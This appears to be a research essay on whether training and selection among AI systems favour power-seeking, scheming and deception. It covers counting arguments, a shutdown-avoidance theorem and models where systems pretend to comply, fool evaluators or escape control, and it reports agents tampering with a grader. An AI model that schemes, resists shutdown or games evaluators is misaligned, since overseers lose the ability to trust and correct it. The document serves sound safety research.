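World models still matter for safety, because Richens and Everitt also show that an accurate causal model is enough to find good strategies for any goal that depends on the variables it covers. A model that covers the people who can switch a system off would help the system carry out their instructions, but it would also help the system stop them from switching it off if the system ever had a goal that gave it a reason to.

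## What training selects: behaviour, goals or parameters

Developers train a modern AI system by scoring what it does and using the scores to adjust its parameters, which determine what it does next. They do not write goals into it directly, so people infer its goals from its behaviour. A claim that training "selects for power-seeking" could therefore be about parameters, behaviour or goals, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

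### How a reward changes a model

After each round of trial and error, reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters slightly, in whichever direction makes well-rewarded actions more probable.

The simplest example is a model with a single parameter, θ, that chooses between action A, which earns a reward of 1, and action B, which earns nothing. The probability p that it chooses A is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which rises with θ. On average, one round of training changes θ by

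Δθ = η × p(1 − p) × (R_A − R_B)

- η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of each change.
- p(1 − p) is the variance of the model's choices, counting A as 1 and B as 0.
- R_A − R_B is the difference between the two rewards.

If θ starts at 0, the model chooses A half the time. With a learning rate of 1, one round raises θ to 0.25 and p to about 56%.

The variance multiplied by the difference in reward is the covariance between choice and reward, so this formula closely resembles the selection term in the Price equation. But the variation here is among one model's choices, whereas in a population it would be among rival systems. If half of 100 competing systems always chose A, and only those were copied, every system in the next round would choose A, while the model in training still chooses B 44% of the time.

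The variation test therefore applies inside the model. If the model takes an action only once in a million tries, the average update is about 250,000 times smaller than if it takes the action half the time, and the action may never occur in training. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, think this is why many current models finish training without some kinds of reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in how developers calculate it).

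A reward can also change behaviour that nobody scored, because many tasks use the same parameters. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the example of OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training in English also taught it to follow instructions in French.

### Different goals can earn the same score

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, imagines training a system to find its way out of mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. The system might learn to look for the exit or for the arrow. Over 1,000 such mazes, both goals earn a perfect score, so the reward doesn't favour either. If the developer moves the arrow away from the exit in 20 mazes, a system that looks for arrows fails those 20, and training can correct the error.

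Selection among competing systems has the same limitation. Carlsmith describes a simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman in which artificial creatures evolved in a world where trees hid them from predators. The creatures became so attracted to trees that, past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave them. Selection had favoured staying near trees because this helped younger creatures survive, but the attraction persisted after it stopped being useful.

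A reward gives developers good evidence about a system's behaviour in the cases they scored, but predicting its behaviour in other cases requires a further assumption about what it learned.

### Two definitions of power-seeking

Carlsmith's 2021 report is about AI systems with three features. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. They also have strategic awareness, which means their model represents fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining and keeping power. Such a system engages in *misaligned power-seeking* if it tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of a problem with its objectives.

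Each part of this definition excludes something. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price has made a mistake, but its objective isn't flawed. A system that runs an electrical grid might have a flawed objective that makes it supply only one of two towns during storms. This is misaligned behaviour and could be very harmful, but the system isn't seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted its operators' attempts to remove it.

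Ngo and colleagues use "power-seeking" more broadly, for behaviour such as acquiring resources, proliferating and avoiding shutdown, which would help with almost any long-term goal. They cite the POWER formula as a formal version of the idea. The designers' intentions are not part of the definition. The danger comes instead from the goal behind the behaviour, which must have three properties:

- It is internally represented, meaning that the system consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours.
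- It is broad in scope, so it applies over long periods, at large scales or in unfamiliar situations.
- It is misaligned, meaning that it conflicts with widespread human preferences about how AI should behave.

Suppose a research agent buys extra computing time. If its owner approved the purchase, the purchase is power-seeking in the broad sense but not in Carlsmith's. If the agent misread its budget, the purchase was unintended, but Carlsmith's definition would still exclude it as a mistake. If the agent has come to want computing power for its own sake and hides the purchase, both definitions apply.

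| | Carlsmith | Ngo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Unintended efforts to gain or keep power, caused by flawed objectives | Gaining resources, spreading, avoiding shutdown and similar behaviour |
| What an argument must show about training | It produces planners with flawed objectives that act on them in unintended ways | It rewards such behaviour |
| What it must show to establish danger | The power-seeking happens on a large enough scale | Broad, misaligned goals lie behind the behaviour |

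Evidence that training rewards resource-gathering therefore nearly establishes that training favours power-seeking in the broad sense, but leaves most of Carlsmith's claim unproved. In an OpenAI simulation of hide-and-seek, for example, the hiders learned to seize boxes and ramps and lock them in place, although they earned reward only for staying out of sight. Carlsmith cites this as a rudimentary case of a system discovering that resources are useful. But he adds that it is unclear how much these agents planned, and the experimenters had not tried to discourage the behaviour, so it doesn't meet his definition.

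Carlsmith writes that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition", so that part of the argument would be uninformative. His prediction that strategically aware planners with flawed objectives will generally seek power, however, could be false. He considers a grid system that never thinks about plans for gaining power, perhaps because training punished every attempt its trainers saw. He finds this possible but delicate, since the system would have to keep overlooking plans it could understand and benefit from. Ngo and colleagues expect such punishment to teach some systems to seek power discreetly, or where supervisors aren't looking closely. These predictions differ about unobserved behaviour, so good behaviour under observation is consistent with both.

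### Krakovna and Kramar's theorem

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to derive what a trained agent would do in a new situation. They start from the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in training were the best available. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

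In the theorem, the agent meets a situation that never occurred in training. It can shut down, which leads to a final state, or it can do something else. If it carries on, there are n "recurrent" states that it can reach and keep returning to. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any training-compatible goal for which shutting down is best. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it could collect a recurrent state's reward again and again. Shutdown can be best only if its reward is higher than that of every recurrent state.
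2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the recurrent states. The agent visited neither state in training, so the new goal is also compatible with its training.
3. Under the new goal, the agent can collect the high reward repeatedly, so it avoids shutdown.
4. There are n recurrent states to swap with, and no two swaps give the same goal. For every goal that favours shutdown, at least n others oppose it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

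With three recurrent states, the agent avoids shutdown in at least three-quarters of the possible reward arrangements. Shutdown here gives its reward only once, whereas in the earlier hub example it gave its reward forever. Suppose the four rewards are 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the discount rate is 0.5, so that a reward at every step is worth twice as much as the same reward once. Shutdown is best only when its reward is 0.9, because the best alternative is then worth 0.8. This happens in 6 of the 24 arrangements, so the agent avoids shutdown in exactly three-quarters of them. With a discount rate of 0.9, a repeated reward is worth ten times as much as a single one, and the agent avoids shutdown in all 24.

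Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions, and each supports a different part of the argument.

| Assumption | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal | A reward function can describe what the agent is trying to do |
| Training picks this goal at random from the compatible set | A share of goals becomes a probability |
| There are finitely many states and actions | It is possible to count the arrangements |
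| No reward is negative | Staying on can't be worse than stopping merely because it lasts longer |
| The discount rate is high | Repeated visits are worth more than a single one |
| The agent can't get back to any state it visited in training | The swap affects only states that training never covered |

Some of these assumptions can easily fail. If the agent received a negative reward for every step it stayed on, shutting down would limit the loss. If developers often shut the agent down during training, the shutdown state would no longer be new, and swapping that state's reward might produce a goal that doesn't fit the agent's behaviour. The proof also seems to require that the agent could not have reached the new states during training by acting differently, a condition missing from the list. Otherwise, a goal that assigned those states a very high reward would have given the agent a reason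 to go there.

The conclusion is also narrower than either definition of power-seeking. An agent counts as avoiding shutdown if it carries on when it could have stopped, even if nobody wanted it to stop. Carlsmith's definition also requires planning, strategic awareness and designers who intended something else.

Krakovna and Kramar asked for later work to relax the assumptions and investigate how likely each is to hold. Ngo and colleagues cite the theorem as extending earlier results to agents that learn internally represented goals. The assumption that matters most for real systems is that the goal is chosen at random. A closely related assumption has been central to a dispute about scheming.

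### Counting possible schemers

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as a system that performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Ngo and colleagues argue that this strategy might work because people are more likely to trust and deploy a system that scores well, and because training is less likely to change its goals.

Suppose a system wants paperclips. If it cares only about paperclips today, it makes some when it should be answering questions, loses reward, and training changes it. If it cares about the number of paperclips in the distant future, and understands its situation, it answers the questions and waits to make paperclips, so training doesn't select against it.

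The counting argument extends this to other goals. A system that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as answering questions well. A schemer's goal could be paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, since each gives it the same reason to score well. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers among high-scoring systems and, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

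Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't fully trust it. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a visitor may still go to a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. Training might similarly favour one class of systems. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals, or about 10^30, for every non-scheming goal. If each training step doubled the odds of a non-schemer, 100 steps would offset that ratio, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

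He is persuaded by a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is good reason to think training avoids it. In 2023 he put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model of somewhat better than human ability, trained by standard methods. He added that training might also select against schemers, because they have to work out why scoring well serves their goals and keep checking whether it is time to act, and this extra reasoning could lower their scores.

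Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody that applies the counting argument to addition. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems. A function that gets all 992 right could give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other problems, so almost every such function is useless at addition. By the counting argument, the network should fail on new problems, but such networks do generalise. Training can also produce bad solutions. Other researchers deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones, and these were often close to the good networks that ordinary training finds.

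*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) objects that these arguments treat every possibility as equally probable, so their answers depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Its example is a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle. The probability that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if we pick its endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle. We can't say which answer is right without knowing how someone draws the chord. AI goals have the same problem, since nobody knows the process that produces them well enough to say what a "random" goal would be.

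Defenders of counting reply that it was never meant to give every function equal weight. As one commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out, many more parameter settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. Counting settings instead of functions therefore predicts that networks will generalise, which removes the absurd result. It can also reverse the conclusion about scheming, as in this invented case:

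| | Number of goals | Parameter settings per goal | Total settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not scheming | 1 | 900 | 900 |
| Scheming | 99 | 1 | 99 |

Here 99% of the goals involve scheming, but only 10% of the settings produce schemers. If each scheming goal had 100 settings instead of one, that share would rise to about 92%. The revised argument is sounder, but nobody has the numbers it needs. Even with those numbers, a researcher would also need to know whether training reaches each setting equally often.

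Another reply is that the evidence about generalisation comes mostly from networks that could not scheme. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to make the agent go for the coin. Countless stranger goals would have fitted those episodes equally well, but the agent learned none of them. This is fairly strong evidence that training does not pick at random among the goals that fit the data, at least for simple agents. But an agent that understood its training could pursue a strange goal and still collect every coin, so moving the coin would not reveal the goal.

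The parody is a good reason to reject the strict argument. It doesn't justify Belrose and Pope's own estimate that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, because a schemer may pursue the same goal competently in training and afterwards, unlike a network that has simply failed to generalise. *Counting arguments in AI safety* accepts that counts provide some evidence, but gives them less weight the further they are from how developers train systems. Its discussion notes that most possible DNA sequences for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would not give it legs, yet evolution readily produces intelligent animals with legs.

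Belrose and Pope also doubt that a system contains a definite goal to count. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at other small black dots. Where nearly all such dots are flies, natural selection cannot distinguish a frog that aims at flies from one that aims at dots. Belrose and Pope consider this ambiguity harmless, because selection only has to produce the right behaviour in situations the animal is likely to meet. This is reassuring about ordinary use, which developers can imitate in training, but less so about a first real opportunity to escape human control, which they cannot safely include.

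### The behavioural selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris analyse "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside an AI that affect its actions, so they don't have to decide what the system's true goal is. A pattern's influence is how much the AI's actions depend on it. One kind of pattern is a motivation, which favours actions that it predicts will lead to some result. That result can be long-term power or just a closing bracket after an opening one. Mallen and Shlegeris use motivations to predict behaviour, and do not assume that any separate part of the network contains a goal.

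A motivation gains influence in the following way:

1. It makes the AI more likely to take some action.
2. The action leads to a high reward.
3. The training algorithm makes the action more probable, by strengthening the computations that favoured it.
4. The motivation therefore has more effect on what the AI does later, including after its release.

To compare motivations, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal diagram. In their example, a coding agent earns reward by passing tests and by getting a good score from another model that judges its work. Reward leads to influence after release, and influence after release leads to further effects on the world. A motivation is fit if acting on it causes it to gain influence. Three classes of motivation can be maximally fit:

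- *Fitness-seekers* want reward, influence, or something that closely causes them.
- *Schemers* want something that influence would help to bring about, such as a world full of paperclips.
- *Kludges* are bundles of narrower motivations that together earn the maximum reward.

Suppose the agent faces 100 tests, and 5 of them are faulty and accept only wrong answers. Leaving aside the other model's score, the results might be:

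| Motivation | Tests passed | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|
| Write correct code, as the developer intended | 95 | Writes correct code |
| Get reward | 100 | Does whatever still seems to earn reward |
| Fill the world with paperclips eventually | 100 | Seeks long-term power |
| Write correct code, but satisfy any faulty test | 100 | Much the same as in training |

Training favours the last three over the intended motivation but doesn't distinguish among them, although their consequences differ greatly. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, applies this to reward hacking in current systems. A model that exploits a faulty test because it wants reward could become dangerous as it grows more capable, since it would look for new ways to get reward. A model with a narrow habit of passing tests is unlikely to invent such strategies. *From personas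 to intentions* raises the related worry that training could improve a model's results on safety tests without changing its motivations.

The general principle, that patterns which cause their own selection gain influence, is close to a tautology. The predictions come from claims in the diagram that could be wrong, such as the claim that passing faulty tests raises reward. Most of the motivations also satisfy the independence test, because wanting paperclips or wanting to pass tests is different from gaining influence. An observer can specify these motivations before training begins and then ask what each would do.

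The model therefore works without a general definition of power-seeking, because it classifies each particular result by its place in the diagram. Gathering resources within a coding task is a cause of reward, so training may strengthen it, but it earns the maximum reward only in combination with other motivations. Long-term power in the world is an effect of being selected, and an AI that wants it has a reason to score well on every task. Calling both of these "power-seeking" would hide that training favours them for different reasons. The AI Futures Project's *AI Goals Forecast*, part of AI 2027, similarly lists power and resources among the goals that training might instil because they were useful for earning reward. Mallen and Shlegeris use a broader idea of power only when they predict, from instrumental convergence, what schemers will do after release.

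Mallen and Shlegeris compare training to updating a prior probability, so a less fit motivation can still win if it had much more influence at the start. Current models remain heavily influenced by the human text they first learned from, and developers can make the intended motivation especially prominent. They treat the counting argument as one consideration in favour of schemers, alongside others against them, such as the extra reasoning schemers have to do. One commenter objected that the argument shouldn't count even as one consideration unless it rests on evidence about which networks training tends to produce.

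Developers also select among whole systems when they test trained models and decide which to release. They might run an "honest test", which credibly offers a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts and reveals itself, while a schemer refuses because it wants to be released. Suppose that of ten candidate models, five are well behaved, four are reward-seekers and one is a schemer. If the test removes all the reward-seekers, the schemer's share rises from 10% to 17%. Other tests may work better on schemers, such as fake opportunities to escape that they believe are real. Training and these tests can therefore select in opposite directions, and a forecast has to include both.

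Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that the model may fail if training depends heavily on the order of events. An AI that trainers punish early for one form of cheating might never try a subtler form that would have been rewarded. The follow-up adds that the model leaves out advanced systems' own reflection on what they want, which may be the main influence on them. It also predicts that motivations will change after release as AI systems gain better memory, communicate more and keep learning. If every copy of an AI could read and write to a shared memory, for example, some notes would spread because copies kept reusing them. Forecasters would then have to model competition among the notes as well as training rewards.

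## Population models that replace the disputed words with measurable traits

Training adjusts one model at a time, but Hendrycks and Vendrov make arguments about many systems that people copy at different rates. In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion about such a population without building a formal model of it. In the post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of such models and asked why they shouldn't be applied to AI.

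He wanted any such model to include people's tendency to copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. He also wanted it to include the contracts that economists study, which tie a worker's pay to results and which people can use with AI systems too. If a system shirked altogether, people might stop investing in it, so the contract would become a form of selection.

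Three years later, again without equations, Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026) that a model "reproduces" when a satisfied customer buys the next version, so selection favours usefulness but also sycophancy. Armies would favour obedience and effectiveness at killing. He judged these pressures "relatively benign", apart from the danger of evil or badly mistaken people giving the orders. If customers reward both usefulness and flattery, a forecaster needs to know how far each will spread. Two population models from 2026 address questions of this kind, using traits with exact definitions in place of "selfish" and "power-seeking".

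### A tree of self-designing programs

Harris models AI systems that design their own successors. Each program suggests a new program, and its code determines the probability of each possible suggestion. People then decide how much computing power to give the program's descendants, which is the program's fitness. People therefore control the copying but not the variation, whereas an engineer who designs each new model controls both.

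The programs form a tree that grows in only one direction. In DNA, a later mutation can reverse an earlier one, but Harris assumes that self-designing programs never return to an old design. There are so many possible programs that a return would be extremely unlikely. The number of different programs that would fit in a terabyte of memory has more than two trillion digits.

A trait in this model is a set of programs, and a program has the trait if it belongs to the set. "Reports false test results" is a trait, and so is "has fewer than a million lines of code". Harris calls a trait heritable only if every successor that a program with the trait might design also has it. This is much stricter than requiring that successors tend to keep the trait. Honesty would not be heritable if even one honest program could design a dishonest successor. Being a descendant of a particular program is always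 heritable.

A trait takes over if its share of the population approaches 100%, and dies out if its share approaches zero. It survives if it keeps regaining a substantial share, even if it becomes very rare in between. It prospers if its share eventually stays above some fixed minimum. A trait whose share forever swings between 5% and 95% prospers without taking over. People who claim that selection "favours" a trait rarely specify which of these outcomes they mean.

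Immediate fitness doesn't determine the outcome, because a successful program may design poor successors. If program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2, B's lineage will eventually outgrow A's.

| | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of A's lineage | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
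| Size of B's lineage | 2 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |

The lineage exponent measures this long-run growth as the factor by which a lineage multiplies per generation, averaged over a very long time. Here it is 1 for A and 2 for B. It equals the geometric mean, across generations, of the average fitness of the lineage's members. A program's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes all the program's descendants. If every exponent exists, lineages whose exponent has fallen below that of the original program eventually shrink to a negligible share of the population, however many copies they have now.

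No such simple formula exists for an arbitrary trait, because programs without the trait can design successors that have it. Suppose 10 of 100 programs are deceptive, and every program leaves two successors. Deceptive programs design only deceptive successors, but a tenth of the honest programs' successors are deceptive too. The next generation then has 38 deceptive programs, 20 from deceptive parents and 18 from honest ones. The share of deceptive programs has risen from 10% to 19%, even though they had no advantage in fitness. Harris calls the additional 18 immigration, which cannot happen in a lineage because only descendants belong to it.

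### When fitness rises, and what rises with it

Biologists have a theorem that average fitness always rises, but it requires faithful copying. Applying the Price equation to fitness itself gives an increase equal to the variance of fitness divided by average fitness. In the earlier example of ten systems, the increase is 0.24 ÷ 2.4 = 0.1, so average fitness rises from 2.4 to 2.5.

Self-design removes this guarantee. In Harris's simplest counterexample, each program can design only one successor, which is always less fit than its parent. People have no alternatives to choose among, and fitness can fall towards zero. The model allows even an intelligent program to design a worse one, and a temporary decline might lead to later success.

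The upward trend returns if fitness has an upper bound and every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only makes more copies of itself. Harris calls the second assumption η-locking. When a better program appears, its locked copies preserve it and outgrow everything less fit. Harris proves that average fitness then approaches the highest level that any line of programs can reach, and that nearly all programs end up close to it. Without an upper bound, a new program can be so successful that its offspring outnumber all the older locked copies, and many of those offspring may be useless.

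Harris then supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from its real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it. The two parts evolve independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. With locking and bounded fitness, both parts approach their maximum.

A small example starts with one locked copy of each of four designs. The more capable designs get 3 copies per round and the less capable ones get 2. Deceptive designs get 1 more.

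| | Copies per round | Share at the start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable, honest | 2 | 25% | 2% | 0.1% |
| More capable, honest | 3 | 25% | 16% | 5% |
| Less capable, deceptive | 3 | 25% | 16% | 5% |
| More capable, deceptive | 4 | 25% | 66% | 90% |

Selection for capability doesn't eliminate deception in this model, because the design that gets the most copies has both. On these assumptions, Cowen's usefulness and sycophancy would both spread as far as they could. But the result depends on capability and deception each adding copies independently. If audits made deception remove a copy instead of adding one, the honest, more capable design would take over. If audits caught only the more capable deceivers, and deception added 2 copies for the others, the less capable deceivers would get 4 copies and take over, so capability would not reach its maximum.

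Harris proves that the *fitness gained* from deception reaches its maximum, which is different from the amount of deception. A program that lies in every conversation may gain less fitness from lying than one that lies once a year. The claim that selection favours more deceptive programs therefore passes the independence test only if someone measures how much a program deceives separately from how many copies it gains by deceiving.

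The same problem can arise for any trait in the model, because a set of programs can be defined in any way. In the proof about locking, the set that takes over consists of locked programs whose fitness exceeds some threshold. That definition is useful in the proof, but it can't be used to forecast behaviour. Harris's definitions make the variation and transmission tests easy to apply, since the tree's branches show where programs differ and the design probabilities show what successors inherit. But nobody knows those probabilities for real systems, and locking is a strong assumption about transmission. A developer could approximate locking by keeping old versions in service and preventing them from redesigning themselves.

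High fitness also wouldn't guarantee safety. If 99.99% of a million running programs are close to maximum fitness, 100 are not, and a single very bad program might cause a catastrophe. Harris shows that the average benefit to people settles at the level expected of the fittest programs, but only if a program's expected benefit is bounded and varies smoothly with its fitness.

He provisionally advises basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. Systems could still exploit flaws in the criteria, but selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving people. The advice is reasonable but incomplete, because AI agents can also try to deceive automated graders. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation that gave cybersecurity tasks to roughly 1,200 AI agents. An independent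 investigation found that the agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The model leaves open whether skill at fooling software carries over to fooling people, which is a question about transmission.

### Alignment as a costly service

Harris lets people set fitness however they like, so he doesn't ask when an AI lineage would benefit from helping people. Lo and Zhao (2026) address that question in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In their model, an instance is a fixed amount of computing, and a lineage is a group of instances, such as a model family, that share an inherited policy. They define alignment as an action in which an instance gives up a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to people. In the alternative, "self-directed" action, the instance uses all its resources to replicate itself.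 The trait is the lineage's aligned share, which is the probability that each instance takes the aligned action.

A lineage gains no advantage over its rivals by helping people in general. If a service makes people richer and they buy more AI of every kind, the lineages that contributed nothing benefit equally, without putting any effort into helping. Lo and Zhao therefore look for benefits that go specifically to the instances that helped.

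They find one in shared failures. Copies of a model depend on the same weights, data centres and power supplies, so one fault can disable all of them. Such a shock occurs with probability p in each generation, which is one cycle of training and deployment. Many instances then need people to restore them, and people may prefer to restore those that have helped.

A simpler example from Brennan and colleagues shows why shared risk changes what selection favours. In 80% of generations, only copies that complete their task leave successors, and in the other 20%, only copies that follow a rule of conduct do. A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80% of the time, which is the best any individual can do, but a lineage of such copies dies out in the first generation that favours conduct. A lineage in which 80% of copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct grows fastest in the long run, although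 each copy succeeds only 68% of the time. If successful copies leave two successors each, this lineage grows 2.6-fold over four task generations and one conduct generation, while a lineage split evenly would stay the same size.

Lo and Zhao's lineages hedge in the same way. Suppose helping uses 5% of an instance's resources, and after a shock people restore all the helpers and no other instances. An instance that doesn't help leaves exactly one copy in a normal generation, and a restored instance leaves one copy after a shock. Four lineages of 1,000 instances each go through 49 normal generations and then a shock.

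| Aligned share | Instances before the shock | Instances after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 20% | 611 | 122 |
| 40% | 372 | 149 |
| 100% | 81 | 81 |

The lineage that never helps is by far the largest until the shock destroys it. The lineage that always helps loses nothing in the shock, but it has already given up too much growth for that protection. A higher normal rate of copying would multiply all four lineages by the same factor, so their order would not change.

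### How much alignment selection favours

People can also reward helpful systems in normal times, for example with data, hardware or money. Let B be the size of the reward as a fraction of an instance's normal output of copies. People reward or restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The difference between these probabilities is r = 2s − 1, which is 1 if people target perfectly and 0 if they ignore behaviour. Selection favours complete alignment when s is above one half and

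r × B ≥ c

The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with accurate targeting in place of relatedness (r). If helping lowers fitness by 5% and people target correctly 90% of the time, r is 0.8, so a reward of 6.25% is enough to offset that loss without any kinship.

Without such rewards, restoration after shocks is the only incentive. The aligned share that selection favours is then

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

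where h_A is the lineage's capacity to restore itself and h_H is people's capacity to restore it. A negative result means a share of zero, and a result above 1 means a share of 1.

- The *hedge*, p/c, is the value of insurance against shocks. It rises when shocks are more common and falls when helping costs more.
- The *leakage* term is what selection subtracts because people restore some self-directed instances by mistake, giving them the insurance without the premium.
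- The *substitution* term is what it subtracts because a lineage that can restore itself has less need of people.

Take a shock probability of 0.02 and a cost of 0.05.

| Targeting accuracy | AI capacity relative to people's | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Favoured aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.2775 |
| 90% | 1/5 | 0.40 | 0.1225 | 0.245 | 0.0325 |

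Together, a few targeting mistakes and a modest ability to recover without help remove more than nine-tenths of the alignment. The idea that AI systems will treat people well as long as they depend on them goes back to Samuel Butler in 1863, according to Lo and Zhao. The formula adds the point at which this incentive disappears. With these numbers, selection favours no alignment if targeting accuracy is below about 78%, even if AI systems can't restore themselves at all. With perfect targeting, it favours none once their capacity to restore themselves reaches 41% of people's capacity to restore them, when they still depend mostly on human help.

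The definition of alignment does well on the independence test, because an observer can record whether an instance provides the service before counting its copies. The transmission and variation requirements are assumptions here. Instances inherit their lineage's policy, and selection can act only if lineages have different aligned shares. If the best share is 0.40 but every lineage helps either always or never, selection can't produce a lineage with that share.

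A term's meaning can easily shift when someone restates the result in ordinary language. "Selection favours 40% alignment" means that instances provide a costly service 40% of the time. It doesn't mean that 40% of systems have good values, or that the other 60% of actions are harmless. Lo and Zhao explicitly exclude internal objectives from their definition. Brennan and colleagues add that matching the behaviour people reward is alignment only if people reward appropriate conduct, which Cowen's flattered customers might not do.

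### How fragile the numbers are

The most questionable assumption is that copies of one lineage choose their actions independently, because copies of a model run the same code and may all behave alike in the same circumstances. Lo and Zhao consider the extreme case in which every instance of a lineage takes the same action in each generation. Hedging within the lineage is then impossible, and selection favours either complete alignment or none. In the worked example, their condition gives complete alignment when targeting is perfect but none when it is 90% accurate, whereas independent copies would have helped about 28% of the time at that accuracy.

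The share also depends on the length of a generation. If developers halved that length, each generation would carry about half the risk of a shock. If helping still took 5% of each generation's resources, the share would fall from 0.40 to about 0.20. Nobody has a record of such shocks from which to estimate p, so Lo and Zhao treat their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

They also assume that self-directed activity harms people and aligned activity benefits them, and ask how often the favoured share would be large enough for people to survive as AI systems become more abundant. It was large enough in 2.4% of 400,000 combinations of plausible-looking parameters when there were no rewards and AI had no capacity to restore itself. Adding a 20% reward in normal times raised this to 36.4%. These percentages depend on the ranges that Lo and Zhao chose, so they aren't probabilities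 of survival, but the comparison suggests that regular rewards are a much better incentive than help in emergencies.

Either incentive might fade. A lineage could spend its resources on backups instead of people. In the worked example at 90% accuracy, spending 5% on helping raises an instance's chance of restoration from 10% to 90%. If spending the same 5% on backups improved recovery by more than that, selection would switch abruptly and completely from helping to backups. People might also stop targeting, since those who check how AI systems behave do the work themselves, while everyone benefits from better-behaved systems.

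Penalties are an alternative to rewards, but stronger penalties aren't always better. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, evaluators reduce the copying of any system they judge to be self-directed, and they misjudge 10% of cases. Complying reduces a system's copies by 10%, pretending to comply by 15%, and replicating outside human control by 20%. Pretending to comply always fools the evaluators.

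| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The figures are copies per instance, relative to a self-directed system that faces no penalty. Compliance does best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, self-direction does better. Above it, pretending does better, because the penalty also falls on honest systems that the evaluators misjudge. Pretenders in this model inherit a tendency to look compliant and don't plan to deceive anyone. The tendency spreads for the same reason that deception spreads in Harris's model.

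Success under a penalty may not last either. If people lifted the penalty and restored systems regardless of behaviour, the ratio of a fully aligned type with a 5% fitness disadvantage to a self-directed type would fall to about 8% of its former value within 50 generations.

### Strategy and power

Neither model contains systems that respond to one another. Harris leaves out communication between AI systems, coalitions and any reaction to what people do, and his programs can't change how they design successors in response to the rest of the population. Lo and Zhao let the human and AI populations affect each other's growth, but each AI lineage follows an inherited probability, and no system anticipates selection or tries to influence its evaluators. The models therefore meet only half of Cowen's request. In both models, people copy the systems they favour, and Lo and Zhao's rewards resemble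 a contract, but no system considers the terms and decides how hard to work.

A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), studies agents that deliberately improve themselves by generating several variants, evaluating them and keeping the best. Generating more variants speeds up adaptation. If the evaluation has the wrong target, it also speeds up convergence on the wrong behaviour, while measured performance keeps improving. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but perhaps slowly.

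These models don't measure power either. In Harris's model, a lineage can take over the population even if all it can do is obtain computing from the people who allocate it. Lo and Zhao's ratio of AI to human restoration capacity comes closer, because it measures how well a lineage could manage without people, but recovering from a failure is only one of the many abilities that power covers. When selection favours backups over helping people, it favours independence, and reporting this as selection for power-seeking would change the meaning.

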